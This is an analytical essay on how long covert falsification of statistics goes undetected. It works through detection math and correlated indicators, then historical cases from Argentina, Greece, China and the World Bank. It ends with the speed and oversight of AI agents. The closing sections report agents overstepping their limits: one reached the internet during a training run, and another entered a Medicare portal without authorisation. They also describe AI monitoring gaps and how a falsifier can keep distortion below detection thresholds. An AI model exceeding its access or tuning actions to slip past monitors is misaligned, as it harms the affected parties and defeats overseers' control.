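A stricter false-alarm limit therefore delays detection far more when the ministry adapts. If the ministry always added 10,000 tonnes, making false alarms ten times rarer would raise the delay only from 6.4 months to 10.8. Against a ministry that adapts, the same change raises the delay from 28 months to 280 and the distortion from 84,000 tonnes to about 266,000. Loosening the limit to one false alarm every 12 months cuts the time the best falsifier can stay undetected to under three months and the distortion to about 27,000 tonnes.

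Monitoring more series requires a higher γ to limit false alarms, which delays detection. An office that watches 1,000 series with γ set at 120 months for each gets about eight false alarms a month. To reduce that to one a month, it has to raise γ to 1,000 months for each series. The best falsifier of any one series can then expect to go undetected for more than 19 years.

The 2025 result assumes continuous observation, which fits power-line monitoring better than ministry statistics. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, extend it to separate observations such as monthly reports. No exact formulas exist in that case, because the total overshoots the threshold by an unpredictable amount. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data, the overshoot becomes negligible as the shift shrinks, so the continuous-time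 formulas hold in the limit. Statisticians had used these formulas as approximations since the 1970s.

They show that the conditions hold for normally distributed data and for exponentially distributed data, which often describe waiting times between rare events such as railway accidents. If a railway conceals one accident in ten at random, the average interval between reported accidents grows by about 11%. In exponential data the standard deviation equals the mean, so this change is roughly as hard to detect as a shift of 0.1 units. A monitor who accepts one false alarm per 120 reported accidents would need around 65 reported accidents to notice it.

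### What more indicators add

The argument from redundancy depends on having many records, so the obvious remedy is to watch more than one. How much this helps depends on what the falsifier alters and how correlated the records' honest errors are.

Start with a falsifier who shifts all *m* indicators by the same amount. The monitor's best response is to average them. If every pair of indicators has a noise correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)/*m*, and the information about the shift is the reciprocal:

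information = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, derive this formula for a different purpose, to show how little a collection of similar successes proves in science. With any correlation, the combined value of the indicators levels off at that of 1/*r* independent ones, so at *r* = 0.1 no number of indicators is worth more than ten independent ones. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies the same ceiling to repeated answers from one AI model and calculates how quickly the value of each extra answer falls. At a correlation of 0.1, the tenth answer adds about a quarter as much as an independent answer would, and the hundredth adds less than a hundredth.

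In the wheat example, the square root of the information multiplies the shift that the monitor sees. A shift of 0.25 units takes 33 months to detect with one indicator. With indicators correlated at 0.1, detection takes about 13 months with ten, about 9 with a hundred, and just under 9 with an unlimited number. With a hundred independent indicators, it would take less than two months.

But a falsifier who knows about the extra indicators will shrink the shift to match. The best run then lasts 28 months again, because its length depends only on γ. The distortion in each indicator falls from 8.4 units with one indicator to 3.7 with ten, and never goes below 2.7 at that correlation. Extra indicators of this kind therefore limit how much a careful falsifier can gain, but don't lead to earlier discovery.

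A monitor who ignores the correlation between indicators also raises more false alarms. Suppose the monitor averages ten indicators correlated at 0.1, looks for a shift of 0.25 and treats the indicators as independent. The average is then noisier than the monitor assumes, so false alarms come about every 26 months instead of every 120, and people may stop listening after a few of them.

This mistake is easy to make with AI auditors, because having another one read the same document costs almost nothing. Bara (2026) tested this in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* with a small language model that read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue from partial figures. Each memo was slightly wrong about the true revenue. Bara pooled the estimates as if they were independent and computed a range that should have contained the truth 95% of the time. The range contained it in 94% of cases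 with one reading per memo, but in 26% with 32 readings of the same memo, because the range had shrunk around the memo's error. With 16 readings, each of a separate memo, the figure was 93%.

The readings also shared mistakes because one model produced them all. In Bara's data, the memo's error accounts for about a third of the variance of each reading, which by itself would make any number of readings worth at most three independent ones. The model's repeated mistakes had a correlation of about 0.72, and Bara's formula then gives a limit of about 1.2, so 32 such auditors would be worth little more than one.

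Bara also proves that nobody can always tell copying from confirmation by reading the reports. If two sources are each right 70% of the time and they agree, the chance that both are right is about 84% if they worked independently, but still 70% if one copied the other. The reports are identical in both cases, so a monitor has to know where they came from or have a long enough record of past errors to estimate the correlation.

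### When the falsifier misses one

Correlation helps the monitor if the falsifier alters only one of two indicators. Suppose the mills' intake and the railways' grain loads both vary with the weather, with a noise correlation *r* of 0.9. Taking the difference between them cancels most of their common movement, so an unexplained difference is easier to detect. The information is 1/(1 − *r*²) if the falsifier shifts one indicator and 2/(1 + *r*) if it shifts both equally.

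At a correlation of 0.9, those come to 5.3 and 1.05. A shift of 0.25 units in one indicator alone would take about 13 months to detect instead of 33. If the falsifier shifts both, the second indicator shortens the delay by less than a month. So an indicator is best paired with another that honest error moves in the same way but that the falsifier can't alter. The hundred cameras in Christiano's story expose tampering with any one of them for much the same reason.

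Engineers who protect power grids have worked out what happens between those extremes. A control centre estimates the state of the grid from meters on many lines, and an attacker may falsify some of the readings. *Quickest Detection of Time-Varying False Data Injection Attacks* (Zhang and Wang, 2018) splits any such falsification into two parts. One part matches some possible state of the grid, and the other contradicts every possible state. Only the contradictory part is detectable, because the control centre has to infer the true state from the same meters.

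At a junction with one line in and two lines out, for example, the inflow must equal the sum of the outflows. If an attacker adds 10 megawatts to the reading for one outflow, the readings no longer balance. If the attacker also adds 10 megawatts to the inflow reading, the readings fit a grid carrying more power, and no amount of waiting will reveal the fraud. A ministry could escape detection in the same way if it could alter the mill, railway and export records by matching amounts. Zhang and Wang think such coordinated falsification is unrealistic for a large grid, since attackers usually reach only the meters near them and operators can secure some of the rest.

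Even a partial attack is harder to detect than the CUSUM formulas imply. The control centre knows neither the true state nor which meters are false, so it can't calculate the scores directly. Zhang and Wang instead use the best estimates the data allow. Checking every set of corrupted meters soon becomes impossible, because 30 meters already give more than a billion sets, so they developed a simplified procedure whose workload grows only in proportion to the number of meters.

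### Assumptions behind these delays

The formulas assume the size of honest error is known. If the noise in the wheat gap is a fifth larger than assumed, a monitor looking for a one-unit shift gets a false alarm about every 41 months instead of every 120. Real noise is rarely so stable. The revision to US payrolls for March 2025, for example, was unusually large. The formulas also assume each month's error is independent of the last, but a mill that files late one month may well file late the next.

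They also give the monitor an advantage, because they are based on it knowing which shift to look for. If the monitor prepares for a shift of one unit and the ministry uses 0.25, the delay is 40 months instead of 33, and the distortion reaches about 100,000 tonnes. This is a fairly small increase for a guess that is off by a factor of four.

A bigger problem is a falsifier who sees the other figures first. If the ministry learns the mills' total before publishing its own, it can report exactly half a unit too much every month. Each score is then zero, the running total doesn't change, and the ministry can add 5,000 tonnes a month indefinitely. A second check on the spread of the gaps would catch this quickly if someone thought to run it, because gaps between honest figures are never this regular.

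The monitor in the model is just as rigid, but this probably biases the results the other way, making the estimated delays too long. It never asks for documents, visits a warehouse or receives a tip. Tips expose more company frauds than any other method, and a clerk who has seen the real ledger can report a fraud without waiting for a total to reach 4.18. The delays are therefore estimates for detection from the figures alone.

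Finally, the cumulative distortion counts every false tonne equally. Ramtin and colleagues also consider other measures of damage, and they find that smaller shifts do more damage before detection as long as damage per month rises more slowly than the square of the shift. If damage rises with the square, the ranking in the table reverses, and a shift of one unit does about ten times as much harm before detection as a shift of 0.1. Real damage may follow neither rule. A country with full granaries can export 84,000 tonnes too much over 28 months with little harm, while a country with empty ones may go short after the first 10,000.

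## Past falsifications: when they were exposed and what could still be undone

Falsification can continue for years if every figure stays within the range of honest error. The best-documented public falsifications were much cruder, and people inside the institutions often knew about them from the start, but some still lasted for years.

The cases can be compared using five dates: when the first false figure appeared, when someone first doubted it publicly, when it was independently proven false, when officials admitted the falsification, and when decisions based on the figure were reversed.

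### Argentina's inflation index, 2007 to 2015

*Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) describes month by month how Argentina's government took over its consumer price index. During 2006, the government pressed the statistical office, INDEC, to reveal which shops supplied its prices and to count the official price of a price-controlled product even when a shop had none in stock. In early 2007, it suspended and then dismissed Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the index. The first manipulated index came out in February 2007, and reported monthly inflation fell from 1.1% to 0.4%.

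Public doubt began the same month. INDEC's employees told the public what had happened and held a demonstration, and opposition senators asked a federal prosecutor to intervene. In May the prosecutor said that serious irregularities had occurred. Because the witnesses worked in the office and were willing to talk, it took about three months to establish that the figures were false, compared with more than four years at Wirecard.

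The size of the falsification was harder to establish. In March 2008, 13 months after the first false index, a website began publishing daily inflation estimates based on online prices. They were about three times the official rate. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, describes the method:

1. Every day, a program visits a large supermarket's website and records the price of each product.
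2. It works out how much each price has changed since the day before, and takes the geometric mean of the changes within each category, such as milk.
3. It multiplies the daily means together, which gives an index for the category.
4. It averages the categories, using the weights from the official index.

Between October 2007 and March 2011, this index rose by an average of 20.14% a year, while the official index for the same kinds of goods rose by 8.38%.

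Cavallo's online index relied on one supermarket and covered only food, drink and household goods, which could have distorted the results. He therefore applied the same method to four other countries. The online index showed annual inflation of 3.00% in Chile and 27.43% in Venezuela, compared with official rates of 3.19% and 29.38%. The two measures also matched on average in Colombia and Brazil. Only Argentina had a large gap, which remained when Cavallo switched to a second supermarket or used only goods under price control.

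Cavallo built the index, so he was not a neutral judge of it. But its results were similar to those Bevacqua's think tank got with INDEC's old method, and to an average of nine provincial indexes from agencies that had resisted federal pressure. These sources put annual inflation about ten percentage points above the official rate.

INDEC's own statistics were also inconsistent. In late 2012 its consumer price index showed inflation of about 10%, while its GDP deflator, a broader measure of prices that had closely tracked the index before 2007, showed about 20%. Cavallo and colleagues explain that a deflator of 10% would have implied real economic growth of more than 15%, which nobody would have believed. This is the kind of trouble a falsifier should run into if the argument from redundancy is correct.

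Argentina's government kept publishing the index despite the trouble. In 2011 it fined private consultants 500,000 pesos each for refusing to hand over their methods. A judge threw out the fines, and the government then threatened to prosecute consultants who kept publishing their estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who were immune from prosecution, published an average of the private estimates instead. *The Economist* dropped the official figures in February 2012, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina a year later. In January 2014 the government introduced a new index, which agreed with the unofficial ones at first but diverged from them within months.

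Publication stopped in December 2015, when an opposition politician became president. That was almost nine years after the first false figure and seven years and nine months after the online index showed how large the error was.

### How Argentine households used a number they distrusted

Regular surveys showed that the inflation households expected soon moved away from the official rate and towards the unofficial ones, before any official admission. These surveys couldn't show whether people ignored the official figure or mentally corrected it, so Cavallo and colleagues ran an experiment in December 2012 as part of an established online opinion poll.

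The experiment randomly assigned 3,138 respondents to seven groups. A control group received no information. Each of the other six groups read one sentence saying that annual inflation was approximately 10%, 20% or 30% according to either an official or an unofficial indicator. These figures all came from real indicators. INDEC's price index showed about 10%, its deflator about 20% and its wage statistics about 30%, and there were unofficial indicators at each level too. Respondents then estimated inflation over the past year, and the control group's average estimate was 28.3%.

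| Source named in the message | Told 10% | Told 20% | Told 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 28.6% | 33.6% | 42.1% |
| Unofficial | 26.4% | 28.9% | 34.8% |

An official 10% produced nearly the same answer as an unofficial 20%, and an official 20% nearly the same as an unofficial 30%. People seem to have added about ten points to any official figure, which was the size of the actual gap. They didn't ignore official figures, since the three answers in the official row differ, or take them at face value, since the two rows don't match. This pattern fits a Bayesian model in which a person first removes the suspected bias from the official figure, then averages the result with other evidence, weighting each source by how precise it seems.

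The sample was not typical of Argentina. About 61% of respondents had a degree, against 16% of the population, and only 24% had voted for the president, against 54%. Cavallo and colleagues got similar results after reweighting for these differences. A bigger worry is that in their earlier experiments of this kind, only about half of the reaction was genuine learning, and the rest came from effects such as anchoring on a number just read. The experiment also took place almost six years into the falsification, so it shows that people had learned the correction by then, but not how long they took.

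The correction works when the bias is large, steady and widely discussed. Adding half a unit of noise to a grain report doesn't create a ten-point gap that people could remember and correct for.

Payments under a contract tied to a falsified index don't adjust for the falsification. Argentina's inflation-linked bonds paid according to the official index, whatever their owners believed about it. The government saved money on them in the short run, although its own pension funds held most of this debt. Investors soon understood that the index was false, and the bonds fell in price. The government then had to pay much higher interest on new debt, including 15% on bonds it sold to Venezuela in 2008.

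### What Argentina got back

The historical record survived quite well because outsiders had kept their own price records. Anyone can use the online index to find what food cost in Buenos Aires in 2010. The official statistics agency was in worse shape, and its new director compared it to "scorched earth". Bevacqua, who had returned as technical director, announced in January 2016 that a new index would take eight months. The government dismissed her again in February.

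Restoring public trust may have taken longer than correcting the index. In the experiment, people reacted almost twice as strongly to news of higher inflation as to news of lower inflation, even when the source was unofficial. Between December 2012 and July 2013, unofficial estimates of inflation fell by five percentage points while households' expectations rose by one. Cavallo and colleagues suggest that years of understated figures had made people suspicious of any low number, though they have no experiment from before 2007 for comparison. If they are right, the falsification made actual inflation harder to bring down, since people who expect high inflation ask for higher wages and charge higher prices.

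A saver who sold a bond after its price fell took a permanent loss. Official poverty figures were also wrong, because the poverty line depends on prices. Cavallo estimated that 25.9% of the population was poor in early 2011, compared with the official figure of 9.9%. If officials failed to count a family as poor in 2011, correcting the figures later could not get it help that year.

### Greek deficits and entry to the euro

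Lock-in came much faster in Greece. A country that wanted to adopt the euro was supposed to keep its government deficit within 3% of GDP. In May 2000 a convergence report, the official assessment of whether Greece was ready, put the 1999 deficit at 1.6%. European leaders endorsed Greek membership in June, so the deficit figure had to go unchallenged for only about a month before the decision that depended on it. Greece joined in 2001.

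*The Crisis in Greece* (2020), a discussion paper from the eurozone's rescue fund, recounts that the IMF's directors expressed concern in 1998 about "serious shortcomings" in Greece's economic statistics. In 2002, Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, forced Greece to reclassify several items. The big revisions came only after a new government, elected in March 2004, ordered an audit. That September, the reported deficit for 2003 rose from 1.7% of GDP to 4.6%.

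Eurostat's *Revision of the Greek Government Deficit and Debt Figures* (2004), completed on 22 November, raised the deficits for the years that had mattered for euro entry: from 4.0% to 6.6% of GDP for 1997, from 2.5% to 4.3% for 1998, and from 1.8% to 3.4% for 1999. A week earlier, four and a half years after the convergence report, the finance minister, George Alogoskoufis, had admitted that the deficit had been above 3% every year since 1999 (Howden and Castle, 2004, *Greece admits deficit figures were fudged to secure euro entry*).

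On the same day, the European Commission ruled out reopening the decision on Greece's eurozone membership. Its legal service saw no possibility of returning to the subject, according to the European Business Review's *Greek membership of eurozone not in doubt* (2004). The Commission's spokesman said the decision was based on the figures and statistical method then in use. By that reasoning, no later discovery about the figures could have changed the decision.

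#### Whether the entry figures were false

Costas Simitis, who was prime minister when Greece joined the euro, denied that his government had falsified anything. In *Greece did not cause the euro crisis*, Simitis and Stournaras (2012) argue that the new government had merely changed an accounting rule. Simitis's government had recorded the cost of weapons when they were delivered, while its successor recorded it when the state paid the deposit. This moved spending into earlier years, which made the old government look worse and reduced the spending in the new one's budgets. They say the change raised the 1999 deficit from 2.5% to 3.07% of GDP, several founding members of the euro had larger deficits after similar revisions, and the EU itself adopted the delivery rule in 2006.

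Eurostat's own breakdown partly supports the defence. Weapons account for 0.86 points of the 1999 correction, and without them the deficit would have been about 2.6%, within the limit. But for 1997 and 1998, excluding weapons hardly changes the deficits, which stay at about 6.5% and 4.2%. Much of the remaining correction came from capital the state had put into public companies. Greece changed to a new European accounting system in 2000, but Eurostat found that this had only a limited effect on the corrections.

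Eurostat also asked Greece for its data on weapons deliveries, and the Greek authorities replied that they had none. It is hard to see how a government could have recorded spending on delivery without such data. Later revisions raised the 1999 deficit to 5.8%, according to *The Crisis in Greece*, and a dispute over when to count weapons is unlikely to explain a gap of more than four points. So the accounting defence can explain a narrow miss in 1999 but not the whole pattern of understated deficits.

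#### What followed from membership

Alogoskoufis (2019), in *Greece and the Euro*, describes how euro membership affected Greek borrowing. Interest rates fell sharply, and credit to the private sector grew from 34% of GDP in 1999 to 105% in 2009. Domestic banks had held about two-thirds of the government's debt, but much of it passed to foreign lenders. When those lenders lost confidence after the 2008 financial crisis, Greece fell into a depression. By 2012 its output per person was lower than when it joined the euro.

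The false figures were only partly to blame for this. Other countries on the edge of the eurozone had similar borrowing booms, and Greek governments chose how much to spend after entry. Nobody can say how Greece would have fared with its own currency. But the figures helped Greece enter a currency union with no agreed way out, and by November 2004 Greeks had been signing loans and contracts in euros for years.

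### The second Greek misreporting

After 2004, Greek statistics received closer attention than those of any other EU country. Over the next five years, Eurostat made ten visits to check the deficit figures and published five formal reservations about them. Greece then misreported its deficit again. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) describes how this happened.

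In April 2009 Eurostat accepted a deficit of 5.0% of GDP for 2008. On 2 October Greece raised the figure to 5.6%, and on 21 October, after an election and a change of government, to 7.7%. The Commission concluded that some of the errors had been deliberate. In one of them, the accounting office had known since March that it should add €495 million for interest, but it reported €45 million. The forecast for the 2009 deficit also rose, from 3.7% to 12.5%, and the final figure was 15.4%. Part of that increase came from the recession and from spending before the election.

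On its visits, Eurostat examined methods, such as how Greece recorded EU grants, and agreed on long lists of improvements. The rules relied on national offices to cooperate in good faith and made no provision for fraud. The European Commission judged that Greece could have misreported the 2009 figures even if it had made every agreed improvement. Eurostat could not demand the underlying accounts. The Commission had asked for stronger powers in 2005, but member states granted them only in 2010, after the second scandal. When a Greek citizen complained that Eurostat should have caught the error, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration, largely because Eurostat had used the limited powers it had.

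The visits brought some quick corrections. In April 2008 Greece reported a deficit of 2.8% for 2007, just under the limit. Eurostat accepted the figure only with a reservation, sent two missions, and by October had raised it to 3.5%, above the limit. EU ministers therefore had the higher figure when they told Greece in April 2009 to reduce its excessive deficit. The Commission attributes most revisions of that period to poor method, so this was probably an error caught in time rather than fraud.

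In the second episode, the detection lag fell to about six months, from April to October 2009. By then Greece had borrowed for eight years as a euro member, and the discovery helped trigger the debt crisis. If lenders had known the true deficits in 2005, they might have stopped lending sooner and lost less.

### Grain reports in China's Great Leap Forward

The earlier example of a ministry that overstates the wheat harvest has a terrible historical counterpart. In 1958 the Chinese government began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the country within a few years. *Gender-Specific Effects of Prenatal Famine Exposure on Educational Attainment* (2026) describes how the central government set impossible targets and local officials, for political reasons, often reported harvests that met them.

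The state took grain from the countryside based on such reports. In the early 1950s it took about 17% of the harvest, net of grain sold back to villages. In 1959 it took 28.0%, according to *The Evolution of Intersectoral Financial Relations between Industry and Agriculture* (2026), although the harvest had already fallen steeply. If planners still meant to take 17%, they were acting as if the harvest were about 65% larger than it was.

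As a result, the annual death rate rose from an average of 12.1 per thousand in 1954–58 to 25.5 in 1960. In a population of roughly 660 million, that meant close to nine million extra deaths that year. By 1962, after the government had reversed many of its policies, the rate had fallen to 10.3.

False reports were one of several causes of the famine, and the procurement figures give a rough idea of their share. Villages normally kept 83% of the harvest but kept only 72% in 1959, so the higher rate of procurement reduced their food by about 13%. False reports don't account for all of the extra procurement, since the government also wanted more grain for the growing cities. The 13% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the direct effect of the false figures in 1959 than to an estimate of it. The harvest itself also fell, and false reports cannot explain the part of the fall caused by bad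 weather. A small loss of food kills far more people when a harvest has already failed. *Gender-Specific Effects of Prenatal Famine Exposure on Educational Attainment* cites research suggesting that grain exports during the famine probably made it worse.

Historians also disagree about how far the leadership was deceived. *The physics of large-scale food crises* (2018) concludes that Chinese leaders were well informed, based on a secret American intelligence report from April 1961 that describes measures they had already taken against the food crisis in 1960. If so, the response lag did more harm than the detection lag, and correct figures might have saved fewer people than the usual account implies.

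The two accounts may fit together, because measures taken in 1960 are weak evidence of what leaders believed during the procurement of 1959. Leaders did not change course in response to the warnings they had in 1959. In July the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a letter to Mao Zedong, and lost his post. In August the government publicly cut its figure for the 1958 harvest from 375 million tonnes to 250 million, which was still about a quarter too high. Despite correcting much of the error, it went on taking too much grain.

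### The World Bank's Doing Business rankings

In one case, the falsification was exposed in time to stop at least the next publication. *Doing Business* was an annual World Bank report that ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments cared a great deal about their rankings. In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), outside lawyers hired by the Bank, used about 80,000 documents and more than three dozen interviews to reconstruct what happened to the figures.

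In October 2017 the finished report ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before. The Bank was negotiating with its member states for more capital at the time, and Chinese officials had complained about their ranking. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked whether adding Hong Kong's data would help. The chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, then took charge of the problem, according to Machen and colleagues. Staff changed three data points, and the published report again ranked China 78th. The lawyers found no evidence that Kim had directly ordered improper changes. The IMF's board later cleared Georgieva, according to a London School of Economics blog.

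Staff chose the three data points much as the covert falsifier of detection theory would. They looked for items open to some "reasonable question", so that they could defend a change as a matter of judgement, and they wanted to disturb as little of the other data as possible. One item was ideal because it concerned a law that only China had, and changing it would not affect any other country's score. Few outside consistency checks could have caught such a change.

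Members of the Doing Business team knew in 2017 that the changes were improper, but they did not report the irregularities until June 2020, after the manager they feared most had left. They told the investigators that they had nowhere to turn and feared for their jobs. In the meantime, staff also altered figures for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the edition published in October 2019. The World Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) made the matter public on 27 August. Devex's *Data concerns reopen debate over World Bank Doing Business rankings* reported that the Bank had paused the next edition, which was due in October. The Bank ended the series in September 2021 without publishing that edition.

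The exposure came early enough for the edition that the Bank stopped, because governments and investors never acted on it. But the negotiations over the capital increase had ended in April 2018, more than two years before the exposure and six months after the Bank published China's improved ranking. Nothing in the investigation shows that the ranking changed their outcome, but if it did, the Bank found out too late to do anything about it.

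### The cases side by side

| | Argentina | Greece (euro entry) | China | World Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First false figure | February 2007 | Deficits from 1997 on; 1999 deficit in the report of May 2000 | 1958 | October 2017 |
| First doubt | February 2007, from staff | 1998, from the IMF, about Greek data in general | July 1959, inside the party | June 2020, from staff; public in August |
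| Independent proof | March 2008 | September to November 2004 | The famine itself, from 1959 | September 2021, after an internal review in December 2020 |
| Official admission | December 2015 | November 2004 | August 1959, in part | August 2020 |
| Reversal | Index withdrawn, December 2015 | Deficits corrected, 2004; euro entry never reversed | Many policies reversed by 1962 | Next edition stopped, 2020; series ended, 2021 |
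| Recovered | A record of past prices, from outside sources | Accurate deficits for past years | Normal death rates | The unpublished edition |
| Not recovered | Bondholders' losses; aid that poor families missed; some public trust | The choice of whether to admit Greece | The lives of those who starved | Any influence on the capital increase |

The time between proof and admission varies far more than the quality of the proof would suggest. Argentina had some of the best evidence, updated daily and confirmed by several independent sources, but the admission took longest there. Only those falsifying the index could stop it, and more evidence gave them no reason to do so.

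Elections did more than evidence to bring about admissions. Argentina's came in the month a new president took office. Greece's two admissions each followed a change of government, the first by eight months and the second by a few weeks. But new governments have a motive to exaggerate the faults of old ones, so even an admission may need checking. In October 2009 the new Greek government added €2.5 billion of hospital debts to the 2008 deficit, and the European Commission complained that the government had given no evidence for putting them in that year.

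The World Bank could act without waiting for an election. Its management, which had largely changed since 2017, received the complaint in June and halted the next edition before October. This caused little disruption, because postponing an unpublished report breaks no contracts and removes no government from a currency union.

### Which cases are missing

As with company frauds, the cases here exclude falsifications that nobody has exposed, so typical detection lags look shorter than they are. Suppose 100 falsifications began ten years ago, and 50 take one year to expose while the other 50 take 30 years. Someone who studies the exposed cases today sees only the first 50 and concludes that exposure takes a year.

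*The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) set out to test a mathematical model of how advisers distort what they tell a dictator. The test required both the false figures and the true ones they replaced, which rarely survive together. Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940 was a suitable example because official figures, later Soviet revisions and Western estimates all exist. Soviet statisticians published the revisions only late in the country's history, decades after the famine of 1932 and 1933.

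There are signs that some cases remain undiscovered. Cavallo and colleagues cite work by Michalski and Stoltz, who found statistical patterns in countries' economic data that suggest systematic manipulation. Such patterns are weaker evidence than a statistician's dismissal or a rival price index, and they don't show when a falsification began or who ordered it.

The sample is also biased toward harmful cases, because historians and economists write about falsifications that did great damage, not about a ministry that corrects a doctored figure within a week. The harm in these four cases is therefore probably greater than in a typical falsification, even if the typical detection lag is longer than they suggest. The two biases do not cancel out, because one affects the estimate of harm and the other affects the estimate of detection lag.

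AI played no part in any of these decisions. Chinese officials collected grain after each harvest, and European leaders needed a summit to admit Greece. The cases therefore show how long people take to expose and acknowledge a falsification, but not how many decisions AI would have made in the meantime. A correction can come too late even when decisions are made slowly, since in Greece a single decision a month after the report was enough.

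## How fast AI systems decide and act

AI systems can act much faster than summits or grain collectors, but "faster" can refer to three different quantities.

- Decision time is how long a person or machine takes to reach one decision after receiving the information.
- Decision tempo, as before, is the number of consequential decisions per unit of time.
- Time to effect is how long a decision takes to change anything in the world.

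Suppose the wheat ministry replaces a committee that takes a week to decide each export licence with a program that takes a second. If exporters still submit ten applications a day, the decision tempo stays at ten a day. If each ship still needs three weeks to load, the first cargo licensed on a false harvest figure leaves port after 21 days instead of 28. At any moment about 210 licences are waiting to take effect, and a correction could still stop all of them. The tempo rises only if somebody uses the program's capacity to handle more applications, perhaps by inviting a thousand small ones a day instead of ten large ones.

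### Trading on false news

In financial markets, all three quantities can be extreme at once. A trading program can place an order in a fraction of a second, place thousands a day, and move the price immediately.

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers falsely announced on the Associated Press's Twitter account that two explosions in the White House had injured President Obama. The main US share indexes fell by about 1% within minutes, KQED reported, and Reuters estimated the loss on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at $136.5 billion. The Associated Press (2013) reported that it issued a denial at 1:12 p.m. Prices recovered after about five minutes, according to GlobalPost's *Dow plunges after AP Twitter account hacked* (2016).

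The false message never appeared on the agency's own news wire, as DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* pointed out, so anyone who checked the wire would have had grounds for doubt. In Gambini (2015), *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic*, the media scholar Tero Karppi warned of "unpredictable consequences" when computer systems analyse what spreads on Twitter and act on it before people can respond.

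The false report of 7 April 2025 moved far more money. Shares had opened sharply lower because of President Trump's new tariffs. Shortly after 10 a.m., posts on X claimed that the White House was considering a 90-day pause. An account with more than 850,000 followers repeated the claim, analysts on the television channel CNBC discussed it live, and Reuters then published a headline citing CNBC, according to Michigan Public (2025). The S&P 500 swung from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain. According to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, it gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, which is about $4 billion a second.

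CNBC corrected itself on air within about 20 minutes of its first report, and at 10:33 it reported that the White House had called the story "fake news", according to PolitiFact. By 10:41 the index had lost $2.5 trillion, and it closed the day down 0.2%. The claims on X, CNBC and Reuters apparently all came from one person who had misunderstood a White House adviser's comment, according to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025), but someone who saw all three might have counted them as separate sources.

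In both episodes, huge sums moved before anyone could issue a correction, but corrections arrived within minutes. They came quickly partly because a single organisation could settle the question in each case. The Associated Press knew whether it had written the tweet, and the White House knew whether it planned a pause. Nobody outside Argentina's statistical office could refute its inflation index so simply, and measuring the error took 13 months. Traders in the two episodes could also reverse their own positions without permission.

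Investors can still lose money when an index recovers. Someone who bought at the 2025 peak and still held the shares at the close had lost about 3.5%. We also can't tell from the price moves how much of the trading was automated. People watching CNBC could buy shares too, so the $2.4 trillion is an upper limit on what programs moved in those ten minutes, and the true figure may be much lower.

### How much AI agents do, and how much people review

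An AI agent is a system that carries out a multi-step task with little or no human direction along the way. The companies that build the most advanced models use large numbers of agents in their own research. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collected figures from company documents for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They use "handoff" to mean that companies gradually delegate research work to agents, then the review of that work, and finally decisions about what to do next.

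Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. By November, OpenAI's research staff were using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of their own. To solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents together for 88 hours. The agents generated 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Pistillo and colleagues calculate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to read them all.

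People review only a tiny sample of what AI agents do. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' actions a week, and people review about 50 of those. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the weekly total must be 50 to 100 million, of which people review between one in a million and one in two million. OpenAI's figures imply that its monitors pass between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding runs to people.

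These fractions cover only dedicated safety review. An engineer who gives an agent a task may well read the result, but that doesn't count towards the 50. Anthropic's numbers also cover only its most-used internal platform. Many agents do minor tasks like reformatting a file, so 100 million transcripts a week is a poor measure of how fast AI systems make consequential decisions.

People review so few transcripts that they depend heavily on AI monitors to pick out the suspicious ones. If one transcript in a million were harmful, a reviewer who read 50 a week at random would find one about every 400 years. Pistillo and colleagues warn that the monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch.

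### How long it took to stop agents in 2026

Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring and adding up three lags: from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. OpenAI has disclosed all three for one incident. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run reached the public internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, and staff stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

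Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives slightly different timings, with an alert after about 12 minutes and the shutdown about two and a half hours later. On those figures the episode lasted about 162 minutes, roughly nine-tenths of it after a member of staff had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, so somebody had to end it by hand. Staff may have spent some of the time after the alert working out what had happened, so it would be wrong to count all of it as response lag.

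A breach in Australia took far longer to come to light. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a Medicare statistics portal without authorisation and retrieved public and non-public files. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system, and the government agency Services Australia runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails the government tabled in parliament.

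| Stage | Training run, September 2026 | Medicare portal, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From the agent's action until OpenAI noticed | About 12 minutes | Up to 54 days (documented by 12 August) |
| From then until someone who could fix the problem saw the warning | 3 minutes | About 30 days (email sent 10 September, seen 11 September) |
| From then until a remedy | Almost 2.5 hours | 4 days to confirm the weakness, with repairs already under way |

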